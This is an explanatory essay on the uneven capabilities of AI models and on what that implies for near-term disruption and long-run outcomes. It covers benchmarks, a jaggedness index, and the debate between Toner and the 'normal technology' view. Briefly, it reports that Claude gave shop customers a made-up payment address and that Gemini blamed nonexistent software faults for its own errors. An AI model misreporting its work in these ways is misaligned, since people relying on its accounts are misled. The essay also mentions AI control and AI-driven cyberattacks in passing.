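# What AI's uneven capabilities imply for near-term disruption and the long run

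## What it means for AI capabilities to be uneven

AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from people. By late 2026 the best of them surpass experts at some tasks but still fail at others that almost anyone can do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof by working with Anthropic's model Claude, and that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verified it. In the same month Google researchers published a test of simple visual tasks. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Models from more than one leading company failed to give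 the correct answer, which is four.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 questions, including the mug question, to 18 models. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the paper estimated the share of families for which a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. That share was 92.4% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 73.7% for the best Claude model, Claude Fable 5.2. On a single attempt at a single question, the two models were right 97.8% and 93.4% of the time.

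People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, so on a single attempt the best models probably make fewer mistakes than a person. The test also exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. People and models tended to struggle with different kinds of question, and across 19 kinds their accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Models are weakest at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

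Views differ on what gaps like these imply for the near term and the long run. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, has argued that even if the gaps last for years, AI could still cause serious disruption soon and eventually surpass people at most tasks (the compatibility view). Others expect the weaknesses, together with slow adoption, to spread AI's effects over decades (the gradual-change view). A third camp thinks the important weaknesses will soon disappear, mainly because AI systems will take over improving AI (the temporary-weakness view). The three camps disagree about whether the weaknesses are shrinking, how much a remaining weakness limits what AI can produce, and what effects uneven AI has already had.

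### Capability, disruption and a dull future

A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as counting the mugs in a picture or drafting a contract. Most jobs combine quite different tasks.

A capability is the ability to do a kind of task to a stated standard, and changing the standard can greatly change the result. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, all 18 models passed at least 98.5% of the task families when one right answer in sixteen was enough. When all sixteen had to be right, the weakest model passed 18.6%. Whether that model "can" count or read a sign therefore depends on how reliable the work requires it to be. A mathematician needs a proof only once and can discard failed attempts, especially if a computer checks each one, whereas a pharmacy needs the right dose every time.

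Superhuman means better than the best human experts at a stated task. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but it did not replace accountants, as Metz points out in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026). It can also be unclear whether a result reflects the ability of the AI alone or of a person using it. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment "when we realised that AI had overtaken humans" in perhaps the hardest of mental pursuits. Marcus (2026) disputes that reading in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. He notes that Alpöge guided the work over months, and in his judgement current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge himself, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".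 Together, Alpöge and Claude did what mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years. The proof doesn't show how much of this Claude could have done without Alpöge, though that may not matter much for the effect on mathematics as a profession.

Disruption means change in jobs, firms, security or institutions that is rapid enough to force them to reorganise. A future without it would be dull, and people could recognise a dull future from ordinary statistics and news. Economic growth would stay near its historical rate, which in the United States has been roughly 2% per person a year for more than a century. Jobs would change slowly, and declining occupations would shrink over decades, mostly because fewer young people entered them. Courts, schools, banks and armies would fit AI into their existing routines, and no shock would force them to rebuild.

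People could use AI every day in a dull future and get a lot out of it. The three signs also don't have to appear together. For example, a wave of cyberattacks could force banks to rebuild their defences in a year when growth and employment looked normal. A dull decade could still end with AI that is superhuman at most tasks, so the near term and the long run need separate answers.

### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

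People noticed that AI capabilities were uneven before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers did well at things adults find demanding, such as board games and intelligence tests, and badly at things a small child does without effort, such as seeing and moving around. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Moravec's paradox as the observation that low-level perception needed much more computation than high-level reasoning. Some of this pattern remains. Of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, 73% were errors of visual perception.

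The word "jagged" comes from an experiment on office work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to use it. Some consultants in each condition were given 18 tasks that involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. Among them, those with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced answers that graders scored more than 40% higher for quality.

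Other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to back, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed what the spreadsheet meant. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks like this one a jagged frontier, because tasks that look about equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

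These results are for GPT-4, which is now many generations old. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) dates the working paper to September 2023, although *Organization Science* published it only in March 2026. The researchers also chose the brand task because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the experiment cannot show how common such tasks were even then. The more durable finding is that many of the consultants, who were trained professionals doing something close to their normal work, accepted the AI's wrong answers.

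Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. In a post that Metz quotes, Karpathy wrote that AI systems do some things extremely well by human standards and fail catastrophically at others, "and it's not always obvious which is which". In people, he wrote, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. This correlation makes it reasonable to judge people by samples of their work. An employer can assume that someone who can prove a hard theorem can also count mugs, but can't assume the same of an AI system.

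In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), Karpathy compared training a language model to summoning a ghost rather than growing an animal. Evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe, whereas developers train language models to imitate text, earn rewards on maths puzzles and win users' approval, so there is little reason to expect the two to have the same mix of abilities.

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that generative AI differs from earlier technologies because its errors are local and opaque. A model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A small change in wording or formatting may be enough to cause the error. A user who knows only the model's average accuracy has little idea which answers to check.

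A toy example shows how uneven AI capabilities can be. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small language model trained from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards that were not in its training data. Given a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. A random board has only about one chance in three million of being within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards in the training data most likely included none of the easy ones on which people learn the puzzle.

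Large models show something similar with general knowledge. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on trivia questions graded from beginner to expert. The people did gradually worse as the questions got harder. On topics unfamiliar to the models, they scored close to chance at every level, including beginner. Five people is a small sample, but the result fits the others. The labels "easy" and "hard" describe how difficult questions are for people, which differs from how difficult they are for models.

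### Putting a number on unevenness

Measuring the gaps in AI's capabilities helps when debating whether they will last. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a jaggedness index, which takes three steps to calculate.

First, express the model's result on each task as a z-score, meaning its distance from the human average in units of the human standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's results vary):

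z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A z-score of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person in the comparison group. Second, clip the z-scores at some limit, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without this step, one task at which the model is thousands of times better than people would swamp all the rest. Third, take the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

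J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(z − z̄)² ]

The index measures how much a model's capabilities vary, but not their overall level. A model that beats people by the same margin everywhere therefore has an index of 0, and so does a model that is equally bad at everything.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models and two tests, AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-1. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American school students. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

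| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 1.99 and −1.02 are about 3.01 apart, giving an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 2.29 and 0.47 give an index of 0.91. The newer model does better on both tests, and its performance is more even because its visual reasoning improved far more than its mathematics.

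Two tasks can illustrate the method but can't establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues leave the measurement of real models to later research. Part of the apparent smoothing may also come from the test's ceiling. AIME has a maximum score of 15, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.20, so its mathematics score could rise very little while its visual score could rise much more. A model with perfect marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, whatever its true abilities were. Clipping has a similar effect. Once a model is more than three standard deviations above people at everything, its index is 0, even if it is slightly past that threshold in one subject and far beyond every living expert in another. Researchers would need to rule out these explanations before using a falling index as evidence that AI's weaknesses are disappearing.

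The index also depends on the comparison group. In the example, the mathematics score is measured against experts, the students who qualify for the contest, while the visual puzzle score is measured against people in general. If the mathematics baseline had been adults in general, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would very likely have reached the limit of 3, which would have raised its index from 1.50 to 2.01 without any change in the model.

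No single person is equally good at everything, so Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of a group, though even a group has strengths and weaknesses. By their definition, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth. Unevenness therefore depends on the choice of baseline and tasks. It also depends on whether the model and the people have tools such as calculators and search engines, which the basic form of the index leaves out.

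Finally, the index gives every task the same weight, whether failing at it would stop a whole production process or have no consequences. Morris and colleagues suspect that very jagged systems are more likely to complement workers, who keep an advantage wherever AI is weak. But they also think that such systems could transform society long before AI reaches a high level across the board, if their peaks are in the right places.

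## The case that uneven AI can disrupt soon and still surpass people later

Toner reached a similar conclusion a few months before Morris and colleagues, in an October 2025 talk at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. She had recently become interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Many in the audience expected very powerful AI within a few years, so she spent much of the talk on why AI's weaknesses might last. In the published transcript, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she starts by observing that AI models keep getting better and also keep being bad at things, in ways that are hard to make sense of.

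Her examples come from 2025. Anthropic let Claude run a small shop for its staff, choosing the stock, setting the prices and talking to customers. The shop partly worked, but Claude passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, gave customers a made-up payment address, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not checked what they cost. In another project, Google's Gemini sold some merchandise online and then wrote a blog post about the software faults that it said had held it back. In all but one case, the software was fine and Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place.

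Many people Toner talks to expect failures like these to go away. Some expect a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could do everything a remote employee does without the employer changing anything. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner thinks they might be right, but she claims that AI may keep getting better and also "keep sucking in important ways".

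She also warned against concluding that nothing much will happen. Her claims about near-term disruption and about AI later surpassing people need separate tests, because either could be true without the other.

### The endpoint and the way there

Toner explains her approach with a simulation of a fluid between a hot plate and a cold one. Hot fluid rises and cold fluid sinks, and she says it is clear from the start that the two will end up mixed at an even temperature. But first the fluid breaks into swirls, and patches of intense heat and cold remain until late in the process. Someone who knew only the final temperature would know almost nothing about what happens to any particular part of the fluid before then.

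She thinks many AI forecasts have this problem. Her main example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It rates GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 as a smart high school student, and then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. The chart gives each model a single level of ability, so it can't represent a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't reliably count mugs.

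Toner would rather study the order in which capabilities arrive, the time between them, and how intensively people can use each one. Order matters because a capability can do damage before anyone has built the capability that would contain it. For example, Morris and colleagues describe AI that suddenly becomes good at finding software flaws and could compromise power grids or banks before their defences catch up. A two-week gap would disrupt the banks briefly, but a two-year gap could force them to rebuild their systems. As for intensity, Toner expects some capabilities to be easy to scale up 100,000 times while others are still hard to use once.

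The order of events also affects who gains power, who loses it and who can manage the situation. Those people then influence how AI develops next, so the order can change the long-run outcome. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) starts from much the same concern. By the time AI poses its biggest challenges, earlier AI may already have changed the conditions under which people must deal with them, so it is useful to ask how AI will first have a major effect.

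### What Toner thinks follows

Toner calls the practical implications the most tentative part of her talk. She doubts that drop-in remote workers will arrive before AI has transformed a great deal in other ways. If they were about to arrive, companies could simply wait and swap them in. Until they do, companies have to redesign their work around what AI does well, which is easier for new companies with no old procedures to protect. Toner expects this to shift power towards the organisations that adapt fastest. An AI system that replaced few whole jobs could therefore still disrupt an industry by helping some firms far more than others.

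Uneven capabilities also imply that teams of people and AI, which Toner calls centaurs, may matter for a long time. People can cover for AI where it is weak, so she wants more work on how such teams should operate and how much their members should trust AI. In ChinaTalk's interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), she said that full automation of complex jobs is unlikely if the frontier stays jagged, and that powerful AI advisers are more likely. People would keep positions of influence but rely more and more on AI advice, and nobody knows how that would change their decisions.

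Chess suggests that such teams may not last. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that computers took little more than 20 years to go from the first hopes of solving chess by brute force to a level where people cannot even help them. Most jobs are less uniform than chess, so people have more room to contribute. But people have to know where AI is weak before they can cover for it, and many of the consultants in the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not know.

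Toner's point about defence follows more directly from unevenness. If AI improves unevenly, its protective uses may be among those that lag, so people who want them can't count on getting them by waiting for better models. She therefore argues for pushing hard now on AI for safety research, biodefence and cyberdefence, in the hope that these become some of its strengths. She also thinks that a lasting role for people is probably good for AI control, meaning methods that use some AI systems to monitor and constrain others whose goals nobody can be sure of.

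### Better than people at everything, and still uneven

A small calculation can test the long-run claim. In the worked example by Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had z-scores of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning. Suppose that later models improve by the same number of standard deviations in both, and that the tests are made hard enough that no model reaches the maximum score.

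| Improvement in both | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Spread without clipping | Index with clipping at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.99 | 2.98 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 9.99 | 6.98 | 1.5 | 0 |

After an improvement of 4, the weaker score is 2.98, which is far above the human average but not quite superhuman. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 700 would still do better. After an improvement of 8, the weaker score is 6.98, and on the same bell curve nobody on Earth would beat the model in either subject. The model is as uneven as before in both cases, with a spread of 1.5, because each improvement adds the same number to both scores.

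Clipping hides this spread. It lowers 5.99 to 3 and leaves 2.98 unchanged, so the index falls from 1.5 to about 0.01. Checking whether unevenness persists above the human level requires the unclipped scores.

Whether people keep a lead depends on how good AI is at its weakest tasks, whereas unevenness depends on how much its ability differs between tasks, so either the lead or the unevenness can disappear without the other. The calculation assumes that the weak ability improves as fast as the strong one, which may not happen. AI could also surpass the best experts at 90 tasks out of 100 and stay bad at the other ten forever. It would then be superhuman at most tasks and more uneven than it is today. Toner's long-run claim covers both cases because she refers to "most or all things".

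The same numbers show that judging AI by its worst results can be misleading. An improvement of 1.02 would bring Gemini's visual reasoning up to the human average. By then its mathematics score would be 3.01, better than all but about one in 770 of the strong students who qualify for the contest. Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that when a very uneven system finally matches people at what it does worst, its average and best performance will already be far beyond theirs. Coey considers waiting for the silly mistakes to stop closer to the opposite of caution, because worst-case performance is a lagging indicator.

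### Pueyo's blob and Fraser's star

Two sets of drawings that circulated online in late 2025 show how AI's abilities might compare with people's in the long run. In one, the writer Tomas Pueyo drew human ability as a circle of fixed size, with AI as a small irregular blob inside it. The blob grows unevenly past the edge of the circle until it covers the whole circle and a large area outside, depicting AI that is still uneven but better than people at everything. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor and one of the researchers behind the experiment with the consultants, discusses the drawing in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. He asks why it would matter that AI is relatively bad at running a vending machine if it still becomes better at it than any human.

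Colin Fraser, a data scientist, responded by drawing AI as a star whose spikes get longer as it improves, while the gaps between them hardly fill in. Some of the circle representing human ability therefore stays uncovered, however long the spikes get. Fraser then redrew human ability as a star too, because people are good at reading faces and handling objects, which evolution rewarded, and bad at arithmetic and probability. The two stars only partly overlap. The Algorithmic Bridge applies this to work, suggesting that AI could replace people where the stars overlap, help them where only the AI star reaches, and need their help where only the human star does.

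The drawings illustrate rival assumptions and contain no data. The constant-spread calculation expresses Pueyo's drawing in numbers. The two Gemini models that Morris and colleagues compared also fit Pueyo's drawing better than Fraser's, because the newer model gained more in its weak subject than in its strong one. AI's progress in memory fits Fraser's drawing better. Mollick cites an attempt to map AI's abilities, up to OpenAI's GPT-5, which found rapid progress in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but very little in memory. Language models don't permanently learn from the new tasks they do, and Mollick thinks this may be harder to fix than researchers expect.

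AI surpasses people at everything if Pueyo is right, and might still surpass them at most things if Fraser is right, depending on how many tasks lie under the spikes and how one counts tasks. So Toner's long-run claim could hold in either case, but only if Fraser is right would people keep work that AI can't do. If Pueyo is right, the only work left for them is what other people would rather have a human do, or what AI is too expensive or not allowed to do.

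### Disruption while people still handle the exceptions

Near-term disruption requires much less of AI. A technology can force a profession to reorganise by doing some valuable tasks well, provided that its failures elsewhere are harmless or easily caught. Coey notes that AI's best-case performance matters most where one success is enough, as with a mathematical proof or a new material. Its worst-case performance matters most where a single failure could be catastrophic. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick's term for such AI, "Jagged AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the board, but Mollick meant AI that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, yet unreliable enough that experts often have to work out where it can be used.

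Mollick's best example is medical evidence. Cochrane, an international research organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question and combine their results. Reviewers go through thousands of citations to find the relevant studies, then extract the data from each one. Cao's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a system that does both with language models. It reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, covering 146,276 citations, in two days. Cao estimates that the same work would take people about 12 work-years.

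Cao and colleagues also tested the system against graduate-level researchers. It identified 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for the researchers, and both correctly rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. It extracted data correctly 93.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the researchers. The project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, shows that otto-SR used only GPT-4.1 and o3-mini-high, two OpenAI models from the first half of 2025.

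Mollick explains that the system could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data, both of which human reviewers do routinely. These cases caused less than 1% of the errors, but they meant an expert still had to be involved. The remaining work was intellectually easy, and the system had already done most of the difficult work.

The figure of 12 work-years is an estimate that assumes one year of work per review, as Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?*. A revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* omits the figure and adds that two people reviewed every discrepancy, which also takes time. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the work went from taking more than a year to taking two days plus the time spent checking.

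Whether this counts as disruption is less clear. The first results appeared in June 2025. A year later, *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) set out Cochrane's position that reviewers who use any tool based on a language model must either check its output or validate the tool within their own review. Cochrane has chosen two AI tools from 48 submissions for a trial on about 15 review updates, with results due in late 2026. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) published the protocol in August as *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*. According to Flemyng, the trial will drop a tool if it finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around its result is below 95%. The researchers in Cao's test, who found 81.7%, would have passed the first threshold but probably not the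 second.

The Cochrane case is strong evidence that AI with obvious gaps can do most of a skilled job, but much weaker evidence that institutions will change quickly as a result. Cochrane can run a careful trial because nothing terrible happens to it in the meantime. A bank whose attackers have started using AI, or a publisher whose competitors have cut their costs by 90%, may not be able to choose how quickly it changes.

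AI doesn't have to be good at everything to be disruptive, but it may have to be passable at a few basic things before its strengths count for much. Morris and colleagues suspect that a model needs at least some memory and planning ability to have much impact, however good it is at mathematics.

### Why one repair can cause a jump

In *Networks of power*, a history of electrification from 1880 to 1930, the historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a weakness that holds back an otherwise capable system. In military language, a salient is a part of the front line that bulges forward, so a reverse salient is a part that has fallen behind. Transmission was a reverse salient in early direct-current networks. Sending power long distances took so much copper that it was uneconomical, and better lamps or generators would not have changed that.

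According to Spinuzzi (2004), Hughes preferred the term "reverse salient" to "bottleneck" and thought that reverse salients usually come from accidents that the people running the system fail to foresee. Once a reverse salient is obvious, it attracts attention. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes how so many inventors worked on the critical problems of electrification that several often found the same solution independently.

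Fixing a reverse salient, the weak part that holds a system back, can have a sudden effect because the rest of the system is already good. Suppose a job has five steps that must all succeed, and AI gets four of them right 99% of the time and the fifth only 20% of the time. It will complete the job about 19% of the time (0.99⁴ × 0.20). Raising the four good steps to 99.9% would increase that only to 20%, while raising the fifth to 99% would increase it to 95%. The average score across the five steps would then rise from 83% to 99%, and someone tracking it might not guess that the system had gone from being useless on its own to rarely failing.

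Mollick saw something like this happen with slides. For more than a year, AI models had been able to read a long document, pick out the main points and organise them into a presentation. But they could not draw well enough to make the slides as images, so they wrote code that assembled rather dull ones. In November 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image model that could produce accurate text and diagrams, and its NotebookLM application began drawing each slide as a single picture. The presentations were suddenly much better, although the models' understanding of the documents had hardly changed. A new, smaller weakness was that users could not yet edit the slides.

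For this reason Mollick suggests watching the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks. He expects progress to come in lurches as AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. If he is right, a long-standing weakness may not protect a job permanently. But companies may not be able to fix every weakness, and some obstacles have nothing to do with AI's abilities. Even if AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait for the results.

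The effect on workers may also change suddenly. Morris and colleagues expect very uneven systems to complement people, but they think a more even system might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than the people doing them, and then replace those people quickly and in large numbers. If that is right, workers could spend years becoming more productive with AI's help, then lose their jobs when a developer fixes the one weakness that had made them necessary.

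### Compatible is a long way from likely

Critics of the compatibility view can accept all of this and still object that showing uneven AI could be disruptive does not show that it will be. Compatibility is easy to establish because it only requires that both statements could be true. Lasting unevenness is also compatible with a dull future, and with a war or a stock market crash that has nothing to do with AI.

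This is correct, but Toner only needed to show compatibility, because she was objecting to two common inferences. The first is that nothing much will change because AI still makes stupid mistakes. The second is that because AI will eventually surpass people, the mistakes will soon be gone and there is no need to plan around them. An inference is invalid if there is even one possible future in which its premise is true and its conclusion is false. Showing that disruption is likely takes additional evidence about which tasks AI does well, how valuable they are and how quickly organisations respond.

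A related complaint is that a view which fits so many futures predicts very little. Toner more or less concedes this when she says that taking unevenness seriously makes the range of possible futures explode. One reply is that wide uncertainty may be accurate. *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for the arrival of AGI. He concludes that people should prepare for both early and late arrival, which is useful advice even though it rules out almost nothing.

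The better reply is that Toner's position rules some outcomes out. If companies could soon buy an AI worker that does a whole complex job without reorganising, she would be wrong about adoption and about the lasting value of human-AI teams. If the strongest capabilities kept improving for ten years while growth, employment and security all stayed on their old trends, the expectation of early disruption would have been wrong. A supporter of the compatibility view who explained away both outcomes would no longer be making a claim that evidence could test.

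The most serious objection accepts that unevenness and disruption are compatible, and argues that unevenness is nevertheless evidence against disruption. Smoke is compatible with there being no fire, but it should still make people think that a fire is more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

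The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a dull future and a disruptive one are equally likely, which is odds of 1 to 1. They also think AI's weaknesses have an 80% chance of lasting in a dull future and a 40% chance in a disruptive one, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If they then learn that the weaknesses have lasted, they should move to odds of 2 to 1 in favor of a dull future, or a probability of 67%. The probability of disruption would fall from 50% to 33%, so it would still be quite possible.

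Toner told ChinaTalk that lasting jaggedness would make the most extreme scenarios less likely, such as a fast takeoff in which an automated AI researcher makes ten years of progress in six months. She said it would also give governments more time to respond. But she was not certain the jaggedness would last, and said that rapid, even progress could still happen.

How much this should change anyone's view depends on numbers that nobody has measured. The starting odds make a large difference, since someone who began with only a 20% probability of a dull future would end up at 33% after the same evidence. All three camps expected AI to be uneven in 2026, so its unevenness now has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. Only weaknesses that persist for years would help distinguish the hypotheses.

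Where AI's strengths lie is also evidence. Suppose they turn out to lie in commercially and militarily important work, and that this is three times as probable in a disruptive future as in a dull one. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given either future, the person who put the probability of a dull future at 67% would bring it back down to 40%.

People who expect gradual change would dispute those numbers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in a July 2026 lecture that the right way to think about AI's impacts is to treat it as a normal technology, unless there is a discontinuity such as AI that recursively improves itself (published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). On that view, AI's impressive strengths are much weaker evidence of disruption than they look, because earlier technologies had them too and still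 took decades to change the economy.

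## The case that AI's weaknesses mean gradual, ordinary change

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades and with people in control of it throughout. They call this the median outcome, not a certainty, and they expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now.

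Like Toner, they expect people to work alongside AI for a long time, and they expect no single milestone to mark the point at which AI can replace workers. They differ from her on the near term, because they think a new AI strength changes little until products, users and organisations have adapted to it.

### From a new method to a reorganised workplace

A capability has no economic effect while it stays in a laboratory. Somebody has to build a product with it, people have to choose to use the product, and employers have to rearrange work so that it helps. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, give examples of each stage and the limits on its speed.

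| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and slow feedback from users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety concerns |
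| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Benchmarks can make AI look more useful than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but, as Narayanan points out, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving and applying, and leaves out skills that are harder to test on a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles what professionals do. The technologist Steve Newman quotes their argument at length in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* and suggests where supporters of faster change might disagree.

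A capability has to be reliable to become a product, and developers often can't judge reliability without real users. One of the essay's examples is a tool that Epic, a medical records company, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Newman compares chess with driving. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, became better at chess than any human in history after only three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took about 20 years to develop, because each stage needed trials on real roads. Most work is more like driving, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Companies keep some of the necessary knowledge secret, and employees carry much of the rest in their heads. Testing a drug or an economic policy may also require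 experiments on people, and societies limit how quickly anyone can run them.

AI might shorten this loop for some skills. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that developers can train a model to write software without waiting for feedback from the field, and that a superhuman coder would have general abilities useful in other work. The claim about training looks stronger now than when Newman made it, because mathematics and programming are among the areas where AI has improved most. It is still doubtful that a coder's abilities would carry over to other work, and AI for hospitals or roads would benefit only if they did.

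Adoption takes time even when a product works. In August 2024, two years after the first mass-market products, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Only 20% had adopted personal computers within three years of their release. But most people used AI infrequently, and it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Computers also cost much more to try, so Narayanan and Kapoor think people may have adopted AI more slowly by some measures. These figures are more than two years old, but adoption can still seem slow. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that adoption "does feel surprisingly slow" given what is possible.

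Newman replies that a few fast adopters may be enough. Start-ups, countries with little regulation, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could use AI aggressively and take business from more cautious competitors. Average adoption might then look low until shortly before the cautious companies were in serious trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, regulation and customers' preferences to restrain the fast adopters, at least where mistakes are dangerous.

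Reorganising work takes longest. Narayanan's main example, in the July 2026 keynote that AI as Normal Technology published, is the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory floor.

Software companies may be early in a similar process. Narayanan divides their work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintenance and accountability. He estimates that writing and debugging was only about a third of the work. If AI made that third ten times faster and changed nothing else, a project would still take 70% as long as before (2/3 + 1/30). Even instant code would cut the time only to 67%. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have modelled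 a similar limit for the whole economy.

Earlier technologies forced employers to restructure jobs, but Second Thoughts suggests that AI might avoid this by becoming flexible enough to adapt to existing jobs. If such a drop-in remote worker arrived soon, the comparison with factories would be much weaker.

### Why a good average doesn't persuade a careful user

Unevenness most directly affects adoption, because users need to know how reliable AI is on their particular task. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans shows how a system that performs well on average can still be a poor choice for someone who can't see where it is weak.

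He pictures the AI as a bridge. The pylons are questions the model already has answers to, and between pylons it has to interpolate, which is riskier on a longer span. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, and a user will cross only if the average is at most 6 metres. The average span is 5 metres, which is within the user's limit. But long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average span that someone walking across experiences is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8), and the user is right to stay off.

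Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When buses are irregular, for example, passengers are more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one.

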